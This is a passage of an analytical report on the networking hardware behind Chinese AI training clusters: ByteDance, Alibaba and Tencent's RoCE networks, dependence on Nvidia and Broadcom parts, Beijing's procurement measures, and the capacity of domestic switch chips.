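ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was running much larger clusters than DeepSeek's on Ethernet by 2023. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin et al., 2024) describes training on 12,288 Nvidia accelerators of the A100's generation. The cluster's switches used Broadcom's Tomahawk 4, a 25.6 Tb/s chip with 64 ports of 400 Gb/s, and each server had eight 200 Gb/s network cards. The engineers tuned a retransmission feature offered by Nvidia's Mellanox cards, which suggests that the network cards came from Nvidia.

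The switches formed three tiers because two could not connect the cluster's 12,288 cards. Each leaf switch used 32 ports for uplinks and split each of the other 32 in two, so it could connect 64 cards. A spine switch with 64 ports can reach 64 leaves, which limits a two-tier network to 4,096 cards.

Splitting the ports also reduced the harm from RoCE's default routing, which uses each packet's header to choose its path and so keeps a whole connection on one path. Each uplink carried 400 Gb/s and each card sent at most 200 Gb/s, so two heavy flows could still fit on the same uplink. ByteDance also connected the eight cards of a server to eight different switches and placed the jobs with the most traffic under the same leaf switches where it could.

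Congestion still occurred when many accelerators exchanged data at once. In the usual RoCE method, switches mark packets when a queue grows, and the senders then slow down. If the senders react too late, the switch sends pause signals, which can also delay traffic headed for uncongested parts of the network. ByteDance's engineers combined the marks with precise measurements of round-trip time so that senders could react before switches had to pause them.

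On this cluster, MegaScale trained a 175-billion-parameter model at 55.2% of the accelerators' peak speed, compared with 41.2% for Megatron-LM, the Nvidia software it was based on. At these speeds, training on 300 billion tokens takes 1.75 days with MegaScale and 2.37 days with Megatron-LM. Most of the gain came from software, such as better overlap between communication and computation, but the result shows that RoCE and Broadcom switches could support efficient training on more than 12,000 accelerators. DeepSeek's 44% is not directly comparable, because its model has a very different structure.

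Hardware failed often at this scale. During one production run of several weeks, ByteDance's software repaired and resumed the job more than 100 times. It monitored the RDMA traffic, which should follow a similar pattern in every training step. A sharp drop in traffic triggered an alert. If traffic stopped completely, the software tested the servers, replaced the faulty ones and resumed from the last saved state. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes a newer recovery system. With that system, a job on 9,600 accelerators spent 97% of three months in productive training.

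ByteDance has also changed how its network sends data. Its veRoCE protocol can spread traffic over several paths and tolerates lost or reordered packets, according to Network Intelligence Research Center's *How veRoCE Extends RoCEv2 to Tolerate Loss and Reordering without Lossless Networks*. The protocol therefore does not depend on pause signals, which can destabilise a large network, and its interface remains compatible with existing RoCE software.

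### Alibaba

Alibaba published its HPN network in 2024. @Scale's *Alibaba HPN* reports that it connects 15,000 accelerators in one pod with two tiers of switches, where a conventional design would have needed three. HPN needed fewer tiers mainly because it used larger switch chips, with a capacity of 51.2T. Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 was the leading chip of this class at the time. Such a chip can provide 256 ports of 200 Gb/s, so a two-tier fat-tree network can connect up to 256²/2 = 32,768 endpoints.

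Each network card has two ports, which connect to separate leaf switches on separate planes. If a leaf switch or cable fails, the accelerator loses half its bandwidth but the job can continue. With a single connection, one failed leaf switch could stop a job that uses thousands of accelerators. The two planes also leave fewer places where traffic flows can collide. Training ran about 15% faster than on Alibaba's older network, according to wuql20's summary, *Paper Notes: Alibaba HPN*.

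Collisions could still occur in HPN when a job was too large for one pod, because its traffic then had to pass through a further layer of core switches, where several flows could land on the same link. The network cards Alibaba bought made this worse because they sent all packets of a connection along one path. *Alibaba Stellar* (Lu, Gao et al., 2025) describes how the company addressed this with its own 400 Gb/s network card.

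Stellar spreads each connection's packets over 128 paths. A 200 Gb/s port averages less than 1.6 Gb/s per path, so an unlucky choice of path matters much less. When packets arrive out of order, the card puts them in the right place. If it receives no acknowledgement for a packet within 250 microseconds, it treats the packet as lost and resends it.

Switches can also spread packets this way, but Alibaba preferred to do it in the network card. When switches choose the paths, packets with identical headers take different routes, which makes faults harder to trace. Using the card also avoids relying on a particular switch maker's special routing feature.

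Alibaba had used Stellar in one of its AI services for more than a year by 2025. Stellar shortened the queues in the switches by 90% and sped up training by up to 14%, though average throughput rose by only 1.37%. This is probably because training waits for the slowest transfer, so removing a few bad collisions speeds up training far more than it raises average throughput.

Stellar also fixed problems with renting servers to many customers. With the old cards, preparing a container (an isolated software environment) with 1.6 TB of memory typically took 390 seconds. Stellar cut the start-up time to about 20 seconds. Lu's group also tested Nvidia's 200 Gb/s ConnectX-6. Its speed fell from 190 to about 150 Gb/s with large messages, while Stellar's stayed constant. However, the group chose memory settings that put the most strain on the ConnectX-6, which was already an old model, so the test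 does not show that Stellar beats Nvidia's latest cards.

Alibaba built its card around a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture, so it could design the card without ordering a custom chip. Using an FPGA does not make the card free of foreign parts, since American companies lead the market for powerful FPGAs. Alibaba Cloud has also presented Panjiu, a wider in-house system that combines its own switches, cards and version of RDMA.

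### Tencent

Tencent's network, Xingmai, also uses RoCE. In 2024 the company announced a second version with its own switches, optical modules and network card. It doubled the capacity of the switches to 51.2T and said that a single cluster could have up to 100,000 accelerators. According to Tencent, the second version made communication 60% more efficient and training 20% more efficient than the first. These figures are harder to interpret than the results from ByteDance and Alibaba because Tencent did not publish a comparable test.

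*Astral*, a later paper that Tencent's engineers presented at the SIGCOMM networking conference in 2025, describes the data centres Tencent uses for its largest training jobs. Most training traffic between servers runs between accelerators in the same position, such as the first accelerator of each server. Like ByteDance and Alibaba, Tencent connects these accelerators to the same leaf switch. It also keeps them together in the second tier, so more servers can exchange data without using the top tier. Its monitoring system combines records from the training software, the servers and the network to find the cause of a slow or failed job.

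### Which Nvidia network parts each operator needs

All four operators depend on NVLink inside their Nvidia servers, and most of their software was written for Nvidia's communication library. They differ in the scale-out network:

| Operator | Switches | Network cards |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (V3 cluster) | Nvidia InfiniBand | Nvidia ConnectX-7 |
| ByteDance | Ethernet, with Broadcom chips in MegaScale | Commercial RDMA cards, ordinary Ethernet cards and its own designs |
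| Alibaba | Ethernet, its own designs | Commercial cards, and its own in some clusters |
| Tencent | Ethernet, its own designs | Its own design since 2024, alongside older cards |

DeepSeek's V3 cluster is the only one of these that needs Nvidia's switches. In a future cluster, the company could use Ethernet switches instead, which would slightly increase latency and probably cost less. Many ConnectX-7 models can run either InfiniBand or Ethernet, so DeepSeek might be able to reuse its network cards.

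The other three do not need Nvidia's switches, but replacing its network cards takes longer. *BURST* (Shen, Yue and colleagues, 2026), which draws on ByteDance's experience, reports that large operators avoid relying on a single card supplier, partly because of supply-chain risks. They therefore end up with a mixture of cards that don't always work together. A commercial RDMA card discards packets that do not follow its version of the RoCE standard exactly. Making an in-house card fully compatible takes several years, and until then the card may have to use much slower ordinary networking to communicate with older servers.

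Even compatible equipment can perform poorly if each end controls congestion differently. Shen's group found lower speeds when their software used the common RoCE method and an Nvidia BlueField-3 card used Nvidia's own. Nvidia discloses too little about its method for others to copy it easily.

BURST runs RDMA in software on an ordinary Ethernet card. It reached 98.7% of the full speed of a 400 Gb/s card using fewer than four processor cores. When ByteDance used it to run language models across a mixture of cards, the delay fell to about a quarter of that with ordinary networking. Software like this could reduce the effect of losing access to RDMA cards, but it has not been shown to match them in training on thousands of accelerators, where a small delay on any server holds up all the others.

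ByteDance also uses older Mellanox cards outside language-model training. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training At Scale* (2026) describes a recommendation service for its news app, Toutiao, that runs on 424 servers with 25 Gb/s ConnectX-5 cards. In one comparison, the slowest 1% of data requests took at least 650 milliseconds with ordinary networking, 1,040 milliseconds with the RDMA hardware alone, and 338 milliseconds after ByteDance's engineers added their own software.

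Operators that mainly run finished models may not need the fastest network cards. *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* (2026), from the phone maker Xiaomi's AI team, calls eight 400 Gb/s cards per server the current mainstream. It also says that it is hard for software that runs models to use all that bandwidth, and that some in the industry want slower cards to save money. A shortage of fast cards would therefore affect large training jobs more than most services for users.

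### Nvidia's network sales in China

Nvidia does not publish its network sales in China, and its accounts allow only a rough guess at their size. For the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia reported $7.88 billion of revenue from customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong, almost twice as much as a year earlier. Shipments to China of its Hopper accelerators, the generation that includes the H200, accounted for less than $0.9 billion.

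That leaves about $7 billion from other products or other destinations. Gaming and workstation chips can account for only some of it, because the division that sells them had worldwide revenue of $7.2 billion. Much of the rest was probably data-centre equipment, which could include network cards and switches as well as accelerators for use abroad.

The $7 billion is not a reliable upper limit on network sales in China either, because Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where its direct customer is headquartered. Sales to a Hong Kong company that builds servers for American data centres count towards China, while cards that reach China inside a Taiwanese manufacturer's servers count towards Taiwan.

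Nvidia's forecast suggests that it may still be selling network equipment in China. In August 2026, the company said its outlook for the next quarter assumed no data-centre "compute" revenue from China, but it did not say the same about networking.

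## Whose chips are inside Chinese-made switches, and what is Beijing doing about it?

A switch sold under a Chinese brand often contains an American chip. Huawei designs its own switch chips, but its main domestic rivals, H3C and Ruijie, rely heavily on imports. Broadcom is the leading supplier. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Broadcom switches could make up to 90% of the switches in China's state-controlled data centres, and that Beijing might tell these data centres to use fewer Broadcom switches. Beijing's earlier measures mostly targeted accelerators, so operators could still buy Chinese switches with Broadcom chips.

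### What a switch maker does

The company whose name is on a switch designs the circuit board, power supply and cooling around the switch chip. It also supplies the operating system, tests the switch with network cards and optical modules, and supports the customer when something fails.

H3C began in 2003 as a joint venture between Huawei and the American company 3Com, and later belonged to Hewlett-Packard. Unisplendour, a Chinese technology group, bought 51% of it in 2016 and raised its stake to 81% in 2024, according to Unisplendour's *歷史及公司架構*. H3C writes its own operating system, Comware, but other companies make most of its hardware. Unisplendour's *業務*, the business chapter of a draft prospectus for a Hong Kong listing, puts in-house production at less than 10% of production purchasing.

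Ruijie, based in Fuzhou, sells many of its fastest switches to Chinese cloud companies. ZTE, mainly a telecoms equipment maker, designs some network chips through its subsidiary Sanechips. It had to suspend its main operations for several weeks in 2018, when Washington temporarily barred American companies from supplying it.

A switch maker with its own operating system can change chip suppliers without asking customers to learn new software. The change still takes time because each family of chips has its own programming tools and way of handling queues and congestion. Engineers have to adapt the operating system and test it again under heavy RDMA traffic.

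### Market shares

Published market shares for the Chinese companies cover different markets and periods, so they can't be combined into one ranking. IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026) gives Huawei's worldwide sales. H3C's *Beyond Market Leadership* (2026) and *Unisplendour Corporation Reports Strong H1 2026 Results* quote other IDC figures, as does Ruijie Networks' website. The draft prospectus uses estimates from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan.

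| Company | Position | Market | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 5.8% ($895 million) | All Ethernet switches, worldwide | First quarter of 2026 |
| H3C | First, with 37% | Enterprise networking, China | First quarter of 2026 |
| H3C | Second, with 12.8% | Network infrastructure, China | 2024 |
| H3C | Among the top five | Data-centre switches, worldwide | Reported in 2026 |
| Ruijie | First | 200G and 400G data-centre switches, China | Third quarter of 2025 |
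| Ruijie | Sixth | Data-centre switches, worldwide | Third quarter of 2025 |

ZTE does not appear among the leading vendors that IDC describes for the first quarter of 2026.

H3C's two market shares in China differ so much because Frost & Sullivan measures a far larger market. H3C had 17.5 billion yuan of revenue from network products in 2024. If that was 12.8% of the market, the market was worth about 137 billion yuan, which probably includes much of the equipment telecoms operators buy.

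Neither share measures how many AI clusters use H3C switches. The company sold about 14 million switches, routers and Wi-Fi devices in 2024, so its average revenue per device was at most about 1,250 yuan, or $175, though its most expensive switch had a list price of 6.23 million yuan. Most of the devices were clearly small models for offices, schools and hospitals, and a company could lead that market without selling many switches for AI.

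Ruijie's first place in 200G and 400G switches is more relevant because AI clusters use those speeds. Its data-centre network business brought in about 5.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, or roughly $410 million a quarter. IDC put the world market for data-centre Ethernet switches at $10.0 billion in the first quarter, so Ruijie's share was probably about 4%, compared with 21.5% for Nvidia.

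### The chips in 400G and 800G switches

Chinese switch makers usually advertise AI switches by the number and speed of their ports. Unisplendour's draft prospectus describes H3C's AI switches as having "advanced" chips without naming a supplier. The ports' total capacity narrows down which chips could be inside, because a single chip has to handle all of it unless the maker combines several.

A switch with 64 ports of 400 Gb/s needs 25.6 Tb/s, the capacity of Broadcom's Tomahawk 4. A switch with 128 ports of 400 Gb/s or 64 ports of 800 Gb/s needs 51.2 Tb/s, the capacity of Tomahawk 5. The port count alone does not identify Broadcom as the supplier, because Marvell also sells a 51.2 Tb/s chip and Chinese designers have been moving up to these capacities.

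The evidence is stronger for the newest models. On 31 March 2026, H3C published a video of its S9828-128EP, an 800G switch whose model number indicates 128 ports. Ruijie showed a 128-port 800G switch at an AI conference in Shanghai that July. Each would need 102.4 Tb/s of switching capacity (128 × 800 Gb/s). Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 has exactly that capacity, while Cisco and Nvidia put their fastest chips mainly into their own switches.

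A company could build a 102.4T switch from smaller chips, but it would need several. With 51.2T chips, for example, it would need six to run every port at full speed. Four would each use half their capacity, 25.6T, for external ports and the other half to connect to the remaining two, which link the four together. The six chips would use more power than one, and many packets would have to cross three of them. Tomahawk 6 is therefore the most likely chip in both switches, although this conclusion is based on port counts, not a parts list.

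H3C also sells a different type of network for large clusters, which it calls DDC. DDC switches cut packets into small cells, spread the cells over all available links and reassemble the packets at the far side. This avoids the collisions that RoCE's default routing can cause. Unisplendour's draft says the design can connect more than 70,000 accelerators.

H3C (2026) says DDC raises effective bandwidth by 107% compared with traditional networking and performs about as well as InfiniBand. The company does not describe the traditional network it used for comparison, and a badly balanced one would exaggerate the gain. Broadcom's Jericho and Ramon are the best-known chips sold for cell-based networks like DDC, so DDC may make H3C even more dependent on Broadcom than its ordinary switches do.

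Huawei, which is on the Entity List, builds its data-centre switches around chips from its design arm, HiSilicon. It is less clear which of ZTE's AI switches use its own chips and which use imported ones.

### How exposed Ruijie and H3C are

Selling AI switches has made Ruijie more dependent on a steady supply of fast chips. In the first half of 2026 its revenue rose by a third to 8.83 billion yuan, and the data-centre business made up more than 60% of that. 400G and 800G switches brought in 87% of its data-centre switch revenue, and revenue from 800G models more than quadrupled.

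Ruijie told investors in August 2026 that the shortage of switch chips was unlikely to end quickly. It has been stocking up, and its inventory of raw materials grew from 1.4 billion to 2.7 billion yuan in six months. Its prepayments rose from 44 million to 501 million yuan in the first quarter, according to a broker's research note carried in Reportify's *锐捷网络-产品结构向 400G800G 交换机升级* (2026). Ruijie's managers attributed the increase to purchases of key materials such as switch chips.

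If Ruijie spends about 60% of its revenue on parts, it uses roughly 880 million yuan of them a month. At that rate, its 2.7 billion yuan of raw materials would last about three months. The switch chips could last longer or shorter than that, because the total also includes other parts. If Washington cut off new supplies without warning, Ruijie could probably keep delivering for a few months, but it would need another source of chips within the year.

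Ruijie could have built the stockpile even if it did not expect such a cut-off. Demand for AI equipment has made many parts scarce, and a company that expects its 800G sales to keep growing would order chips early.

US controls have so far affected mainly H3C's server business. Computing products grew from 46% of Unisplendour's revenue from its own digital products and services in 2022 to 65% in the first half of 2025, while network products fell from 37% to 27%. *China ICT vendor H3C enters new AI server chapter* (Li, 2026) reports that the controls continue to limit the supply of high-end AI servers in China. H3C can normally still buy Broadcom's switch chips.

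Unisplendour (2026) says in a summary of its 2025 annual report that it is speeding up work on a full range of products for AI computing and for replacing foreign technology. Many of its customers are government bodies, telecoms operators and banks, which are under the most pressure to buy Chinese. H3C cannot easily meet that demand with its own chips because its chip-design arm is on the Entity List.

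### The survey of Broadcom switches

The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) oversees China's large state-owned companies, including the telecoms operators China Mobile and China Telecom. On 23 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that SASAC had spent recent weeks finding out how widely state-controlled data centres use Broadcom's switches (summarised in Reuters' *China surveys Broadcom switch use in state data centers, FT reports*, 2026). According to preliminary findings, Broadcom's switches could account for as much as 90% of the equipment in use.

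The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not immediately verify it, and could not reach Broadcom or SASAC outside business hours. SASAC has a plausible reason to carry out such a survey, since Beijing is running a "domestic chips for domestic use" campaign to spread Chinese semiconductors through the public sector. But a single report from unnamed sources is weak evidence for a precise market share.

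The 90% figure is also ambiguous. Broadcom mostly sells Ethernet switch chips to other companies, so "Broadcom switches" probably means switches from H3C, Ruijie and others that contain its chips. The figure could be a share of the number of switches, their cost or their total capacity, and these shares could be very different because one 51.2T switch for an AI cluster has as much capacity as dozens of older ones.

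The figure is hard to reconcile with Huawei's sales if it covers every switch in these data centres. Huawei has a strong position with Chinese telecoms operators, and its recent switches should not contain Broadcom chips. If 90% of all the switches did, Huawei would have to share the other 10% with every other supplier of switches without them. The estimate would make more sense if it covered only the fastest switches or a limited group of sites, or if it included Huawei models from before the US restrictions, some of which used Broadcom chips.

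The Financial Times reported that the survey also asked about bundling, in which a supplier sells one product only if the customer buys another, and about purchase commitments, which oblige a customer to buy a set amount. Either could discourage a switch maker from ordering some of its chips from a Chinese designer, even one with a suitable chip.

Chinese competition officials were already separately assessing whether Broadcom had broken pledges it made to win approval for its purchase of the software maker VMware, according to *Broadcom under scrutiny in China for potential breach of merger promises* (Li, 2025). In September 2025 the same regulator had accused Nvidia of breaking the conditions on its purchase of Mellanox.

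SASAC may follow the survey with informal guidance telling state-run data centres to scale back their use of Broadcom switches. Such guidance often has no published text, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether SASAC had issued it or how far it went. It could still be effective, because SASAC evaluates the performance of the companies it oversees. "Scale back" suggests a gradual reduction, perhaps starting with new purchases, which would let operators keep switches that already work.

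The guidance would exempt private companies, according to the Financial Times. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could therefore keep buying Broadcom-based switches. State operators might find it harder to comply than the wording suggests, because replacing H3C and Ruijie with Huawei, the obvious alternative, would leave them dependent on one domestic supplier. H3C and Ruijie could keep their state customers only by offering enough models with Chinese chips.

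### Beijing's other measures against foreign equipment

Chinese authorities have taken several other steps against American technology since 2024. Few of them clearly cover the chip inside a Chinese-made switch.

| Measure | Buyers affected | Does it reach network equipment? |
|---|---|---|
| Target of more than 50% domestic chips | AI data centres in Shanghai, reportedly extended nationwide | The Shanghai text names only computing and storage chips |
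| Pressure over the H20, RTX Pro 6000D and H200 | Private technology companies | Only the parts built into the servers |
| Bar on foreign AI chips, November 2025 | State-funded data centres | Unclear for Nvidia's network products; no for Broadcom's chips |
| Preference for domestic products, from 2026 | Government bodies | Yes, but a switch with a foreign chip may qualify as domestic |
| Ban on products from 46 US companies, June 2026 | Government bodies | Only if a listed company makes it |
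| Plan for 80% domestic technology | State data centres built over five years | Probably, depending on how officials count |

The oldest of these is a 2024 Shanghai guideline, which called for more than half of the computing and storage chips in the city's AI data centres to be domestic by 2025. An operator could meet that target without changing any switches. PC Gamer reports that the government has since applied the 50% requirement across the country.

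#### Pressure on buyers of Nvidia's accelerators

In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security weaknesses in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. That September, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another accelerator Nvidia made for China. Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) carried a correction after the Financial Times withdrew its statement that the order covered all of Nvidia's AI chips.

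An American licence is not enough for a Chinese company to buy Nvidia's H200 accelerator. *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in July that Washington had allowed ZTE to buy the chip, as it had Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but that Beijing would have the final say. Beijing's restrictions on accelerators, like Washington's, affect the network parts inside a server but not cards or switches sold separately.

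They might even increase demand for Broadcom's chips. *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers* (Li, 2026) describes how Chinese companies are moving more of their spending to domestic accelerators. Those accelerators can use the same Ethernet switches. If they are slower than Nvidia's, an operator needs more of them for the same job, and more ports to connect them.

#### The bar on Nvidia in state data centres

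In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had ordered state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along, according to investingLive (2025).

By the time of the Broadcom survey, the Financial Times was describing a ban on "Nvidia products" in state-backed data centres. Taken literally, that would cover Nvidia's InfiniBand switches and ConnectX network cards as well as its accelerators. If the rule covers only AI chips, a state data centre could still connect Huawei accelerators with Nvidia network cards. Neither reading covers Broadcom, so its switches could remain common in data centres that no longer buy Nvidia's accelerators.

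#### Government procurement

China's preference for domestic products in government procurement took effect in January 2026. When officials compare bids, they cut the price of a domestic product by 20%, so a bid of 10 million yuan counts as 8 million. To count as domestic, a product must be made in China. The government is also phasing in a minimum share of cost that must come from Chinese-made components, and it can require that certain key components be made in China or certain production steps be done there.

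Switch suppliers already use the rule. In *关于符合本国产品标准的声明函* (2026), a declaration for a tender in Henan province, a supplier certifies that a Ruijie aggregation switch made in Fuzhou is a domestic product. The form still has "prescribed proportion" in place of a figure for the required share of Chinese components, has blanks for the key components and production steps, and does not name the switch chip's maker.

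Those details will determine whether the rule affects Broadcom. Suppose a switch contains 100,000 yuan of components, all made in China except a 30,000-yuan switch chip. Its domestic share is 70%, so it would pass a 60% threshold. It would fail at any threshold if officials named the switch chip as a key component that must be made in China. State-owned companies generally buy under separate rules, so a stricter version of the rule would not automatically apply to a China Mobile data centre.

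Hsiao (2026), in *China bars govt purchases of products from 46 US firms*, reports that a second procurement measure bars public purchases of products from named American companies but exempts US-invested companies operating in China. Even if Broadcom were on the list, an H3C switch with a Broadcom chip would be an H3C product, so the ban would stop a ministry from buying it only if officials also applied the ban to components.

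#### State telecoms operators and the 2 trillion yuan plan

State-owned telecoms operators are also buying more domestic hardware, though the clearest example involves servers rather than switches. China Telecom ordered about 40,000 servers for $1.7 billion in June 2026, and sellers of machines based on Huawei's Kunpeng processors won much of the business, according to *Huawei partners win big as China Telecom snaps up servers for self-reliance* (Liu, 2026).

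A much larger programme could affect networking equipment. Beijing is preparing to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *China's CNY2tn data center plan puts domestic AI chips at the core* (Gao, 2026). China Mobile, China Telecom and other state companies would operate most of the sites and connect them to one another, according to Capacity's *China plans $295bn state-directed AI buildout* (2026). BTW Media's *China puts telecom carriers into AI compute* reports that at least 80% of the key technology would have to come from domestic suppliers.

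An 80% rule could leave room for American switch chips. If it applied to total spending on equipment, and the network accounted for a fifth of that spending, an operator could comply by buying only Chinese accelerators and servers and importing the entire network. The operator would have even more room if officials counted an H3C or Ruijie switch as fully domestic. A separate 80% requirement for switch chips would be much stricter, and many state operators would fail it today if SASAC's estimate of Broadcom's share is roughly correct.

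## Can Chinese firms make their own switch chips and network cards?

Chinese companies can design switch chips and network cards that are fast enough for large AI clusters, but their designs are generally one or two generations behind those of Broadcom and Nvidia. Manufacturing may now hold them back more than design. In November 2026, a US rule cut most Chinese designers off from the advanced processes of TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips. Their main alternative is SMIC, China's largest foundry, where they compete for capacity with designers of AI accelerators.

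### Why SerDes limit a switch chip

Broadcom has doubled the capacity of its Tomahawk switch chips with every generation, sometimes by adding SerDes lanes and sometimes by making them faster.

| Broadcom chip | Announced | Process | SerDes lanes | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | 2014 | 28 nm | 128 × 25 Gb/s | 3.2T |
| Tomahawk 2 | 2016 | 16 nm | 256 × 25 Gb/s | 6.4T |
| Tomahawk 3 | 2017 | 16 nm | 256 × 50 Gb/s | 12.8T |
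| Tomahawk 4 | 2019 | 7 nm | 512 × 50 Gb/s | 25.6T |
| Tomahawk 5 | 2022 | 5 nm | 512 × 100 Gb/s | 51.2T |
| Tomahawk 6 | 2025 | 3 nm | 512 × 200 Gb/s | 102.4T |

Adding lanes gets harder because each lane needs four electrical contacts, two to send and two to receive. A chip with 512 lanes has 2,048 contacts for data alone, and they have to fit under the package without their signals interfering with each other.

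Faster lanes are harder to design. A 100 Gb/s lane sends about 53 billion symbols a second, each at one of four voltage levels, so every symbol carries two bits. The circuit board weakens and smears the signal, and the receiver then has about 19 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to identify each symbol's level, or half that at 200 Gb/s.

Much of a SerDes is analogue circuitry tuned to the behaviour of one foundry's transistors. A designer who moves a switch chip from TSMC to SMIC can reuse most of the digital logic, but has to redesign the SerDes and test it on new silicon. Many chip companies avoid this work by licensing finished SerDes designs. Synopsys and Cadence, two of the leading suppliers, are American and would normally need a US licence to supply companies on the Entity List. Several Chinese firms now offer 100 Gb/s SerDes, which is enough for a 51.2T chip, but there is little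 public evidence of a Chinese switch chip with 200 Gb/s lanes in volume production.

### The domestic switch chips

Huawei is the furthest ahead. It sells a liquid-cooled switch with 128 ports of 400 Gb/s, or 51.2 Tb/s in total, and has advertised a model with 128 ports of 800 Gb/s. Huawei rarely publishes details of its switch chips, so the 800 Gb/s model could contain one 102.4 Tb/s chip or several smaller ones. Huawei keeps the chips for its own equipment, so H3C and Ruijie cannot use them to replace Broadcom's.

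ZTE also sells 51.2T switches, and in 2025 it presented Lingyun, its own high-capacity switch chip for AI systems. It has said less about how many it ships.

Centec is the most important domestic supplier for other switch makers. Its largest shareholder is the state-owned China Zhenhua Electronics. Its fastest chips, the Arctic series, reach 25.6 Tb/s and support 800G ports, which implies lanes of 100 Gb/s. Centec sent samples to customers at the end of 2023, four years after Broadcom announced a chip of the same capacity. By September 2025 customers were gradually putting the high-end chips to use, according to the title of an earlier research note listed in Kaiyuan Securities' *营收增速符合预期，超节点龙头研发持续加速* (2026).

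| Designer | Fastest switch or chip | SerDes speed | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 51.2T switch; 102.4T switch advertised | Probably 100 Gb/s in the 51.2T model | Undisclosed | 51.2T on sale, in Huawei's own switches |
| ZTE | 51.2T switch; Lingyun chip | Probably 100 Gb/s | Undisclosed | Switch on sale; chip announced |
| Centec | 25.6T chip | 100 Gb/s | Undisclosed | Sampled in 2023, in gradual use by 2025 |
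| Start-ups such as Clounix | Data-centre switch chips | Varies | Mostly undisclosed | Little evidence of large shipments |

Judging by its accounts, Centec has probably not yet replaced Broadcom in many fast switches. Its revenue grew by only 6% in 2025, to 1.15 billion yuan, and it lost 150 million yuan, according to Ping Securities' *全年毛利率大幅提升，持续加码研发投入* (2026). Ruijie alone probably spends as much on parts in about six weeks as Centec earned in revenue that year. If Centec had been supplying the chips for a large share of the country's 400G and 800G switches, its sales should have grown much faster during a boom in AI equipment.

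Centec is spending heavily to catch up. Its first-quarter report (2026) shows that it spent 123 million yuan on research and development, against revenue of 248 million. Chasing Securities (2026) forecast revenue of 2.8 billion yuan in 2028 and a first annual profit in 2027 in *研发蓄力静待花开，高端突破拥抱算力浪潮*. Investors expect more than that. In early May 2026, Centec's market value was 132 billion yuan, about 115 times its 2025 revenue.

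H3C's chip-design arm instead developed the Engiant 660, a 16 nm network processor with a capacity of 1.2T, designed for routers. It is no substitute for a Tomahawk, because an AI switch needs very high capacity, whereas routers need flexible processing of each packet.

### What a generation's lag costs

A cluster with 8,192 endpoints, each connected at 400 Gb/s, needs 192 switches with one 51.2T chip each to build a fat tree that lets all the endpoints send at full speed. Each chip provides 128 ports at 400 Gb/s. A leaf switch connects 64 endpoints and uses its other 64 ports for uplinks, so the cluster needs 8,192/64 = 128 leaf switches. Their 8,192 uplinks fill 64 spine switches of 128 ports each.

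A 25.6T chip provides only 64 ports. Two tiers of such switches connect at most 2,048 endpoints, so this cluster needs a third. With 32 endpoints per leaf, it needs 256 leaf switches, 256 in the middle tier and 128 at the top, or 640 in all. It now has 8,192 links between the bottom and middle tiers and 8,192 more between the middle and top.

| Switch chip | 400G ports | Tiers | Switches | Links between switches |
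|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102.4T | 256 | 2 | 96 | 8,192 |
| 51.2T | 128 | 2 | 192 | 8,192 |
| 25.6T | 64 | 3 | 640 | 16,384 |
| 12.8T | 32 | 3 | 1,280 | 16,384 |

At this cluster size, the step from 51.2T to 25.6T therefore more than triples the number of switches, while the step from 25.6T to 12.8T only doubles it. A cluster of 2,048 endpoints would still need only two tiers with 64-port switches, and the operator would need 96 switches instead of 48.

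The 8,192 extra links need 16,384 more optical modules if all of them run over fibre. At about 10 watts each, the modules draw roughly 160 kilowatts, about 3% of what 8,192 accelerators draw at 700 watts each. The longest route through the network also grows from three switches to five. In DeepSeek's RoCE tests, a route across several switches took two microseconds longer than a route through one, so the two extra switches might add about another two microseconds.

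DeepSeek estimates that a three-tier network costs $3,110 more per endpoint than a two-tier one, or about $25 million more for 8,192 endpoints. If each accelerator and its share of the server cost $30,000, this extra cost would be about a tenth of what the operator spent on servers. DeepSeek assumes 64-port switches in both networks. A 128-port switch costs more, so the real difference would probably be smaller.

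Operators can avoid much of this penalty with parallel planes like DeepSeek's. If the cluster is split into eight planes, each has only 1,024 endpoints, which 64-port switches can connect in two tiers. Each plane needs 32 leaves and 16 spines, so the cluster needs 8 × 48 = 384 switches. That is twice as many as with 51.2T chips, but the number of links between switches is the same.

This design works for up to 16,384 accelerators with 25.6T chips, or 4,096 with 12.8T chips. So a Chinese operator with a good supply of Centec's fastest chip could build a full-speed network for a fairly large training cluster, though it would take more equipment, space and power. Much larger clusters would need a third tier of switches, or would have less bandwidth between groups of servers.

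### Network cards

The electrical part of a network card is easier to build than a switch's. A 400 Gb/s card needs only four 100 Gb/s lanes on the network side, while a 51.2T switch chip has 512. The card also needs a fast connection to the server. Sixteen lanes of PCIe 4.0, an older standard for plug-in cards, carry about 256 Gb/s, so a 400 Gb/s card needs PCIe 5.0, and an 800 Gb/s card needs PCIe 6.0 or another faster link.

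RDMA is the difficult part of making a network card. At 400 Gb/s, a packet with 4,096 bytes of data arrives every 82 nanoseconds. In that time, the card has to find the right connection among thousands, check that the sender may write to the memory address, store the data and track missing packets. It also has to control congestion in a way that works with other manufacturers' cards.

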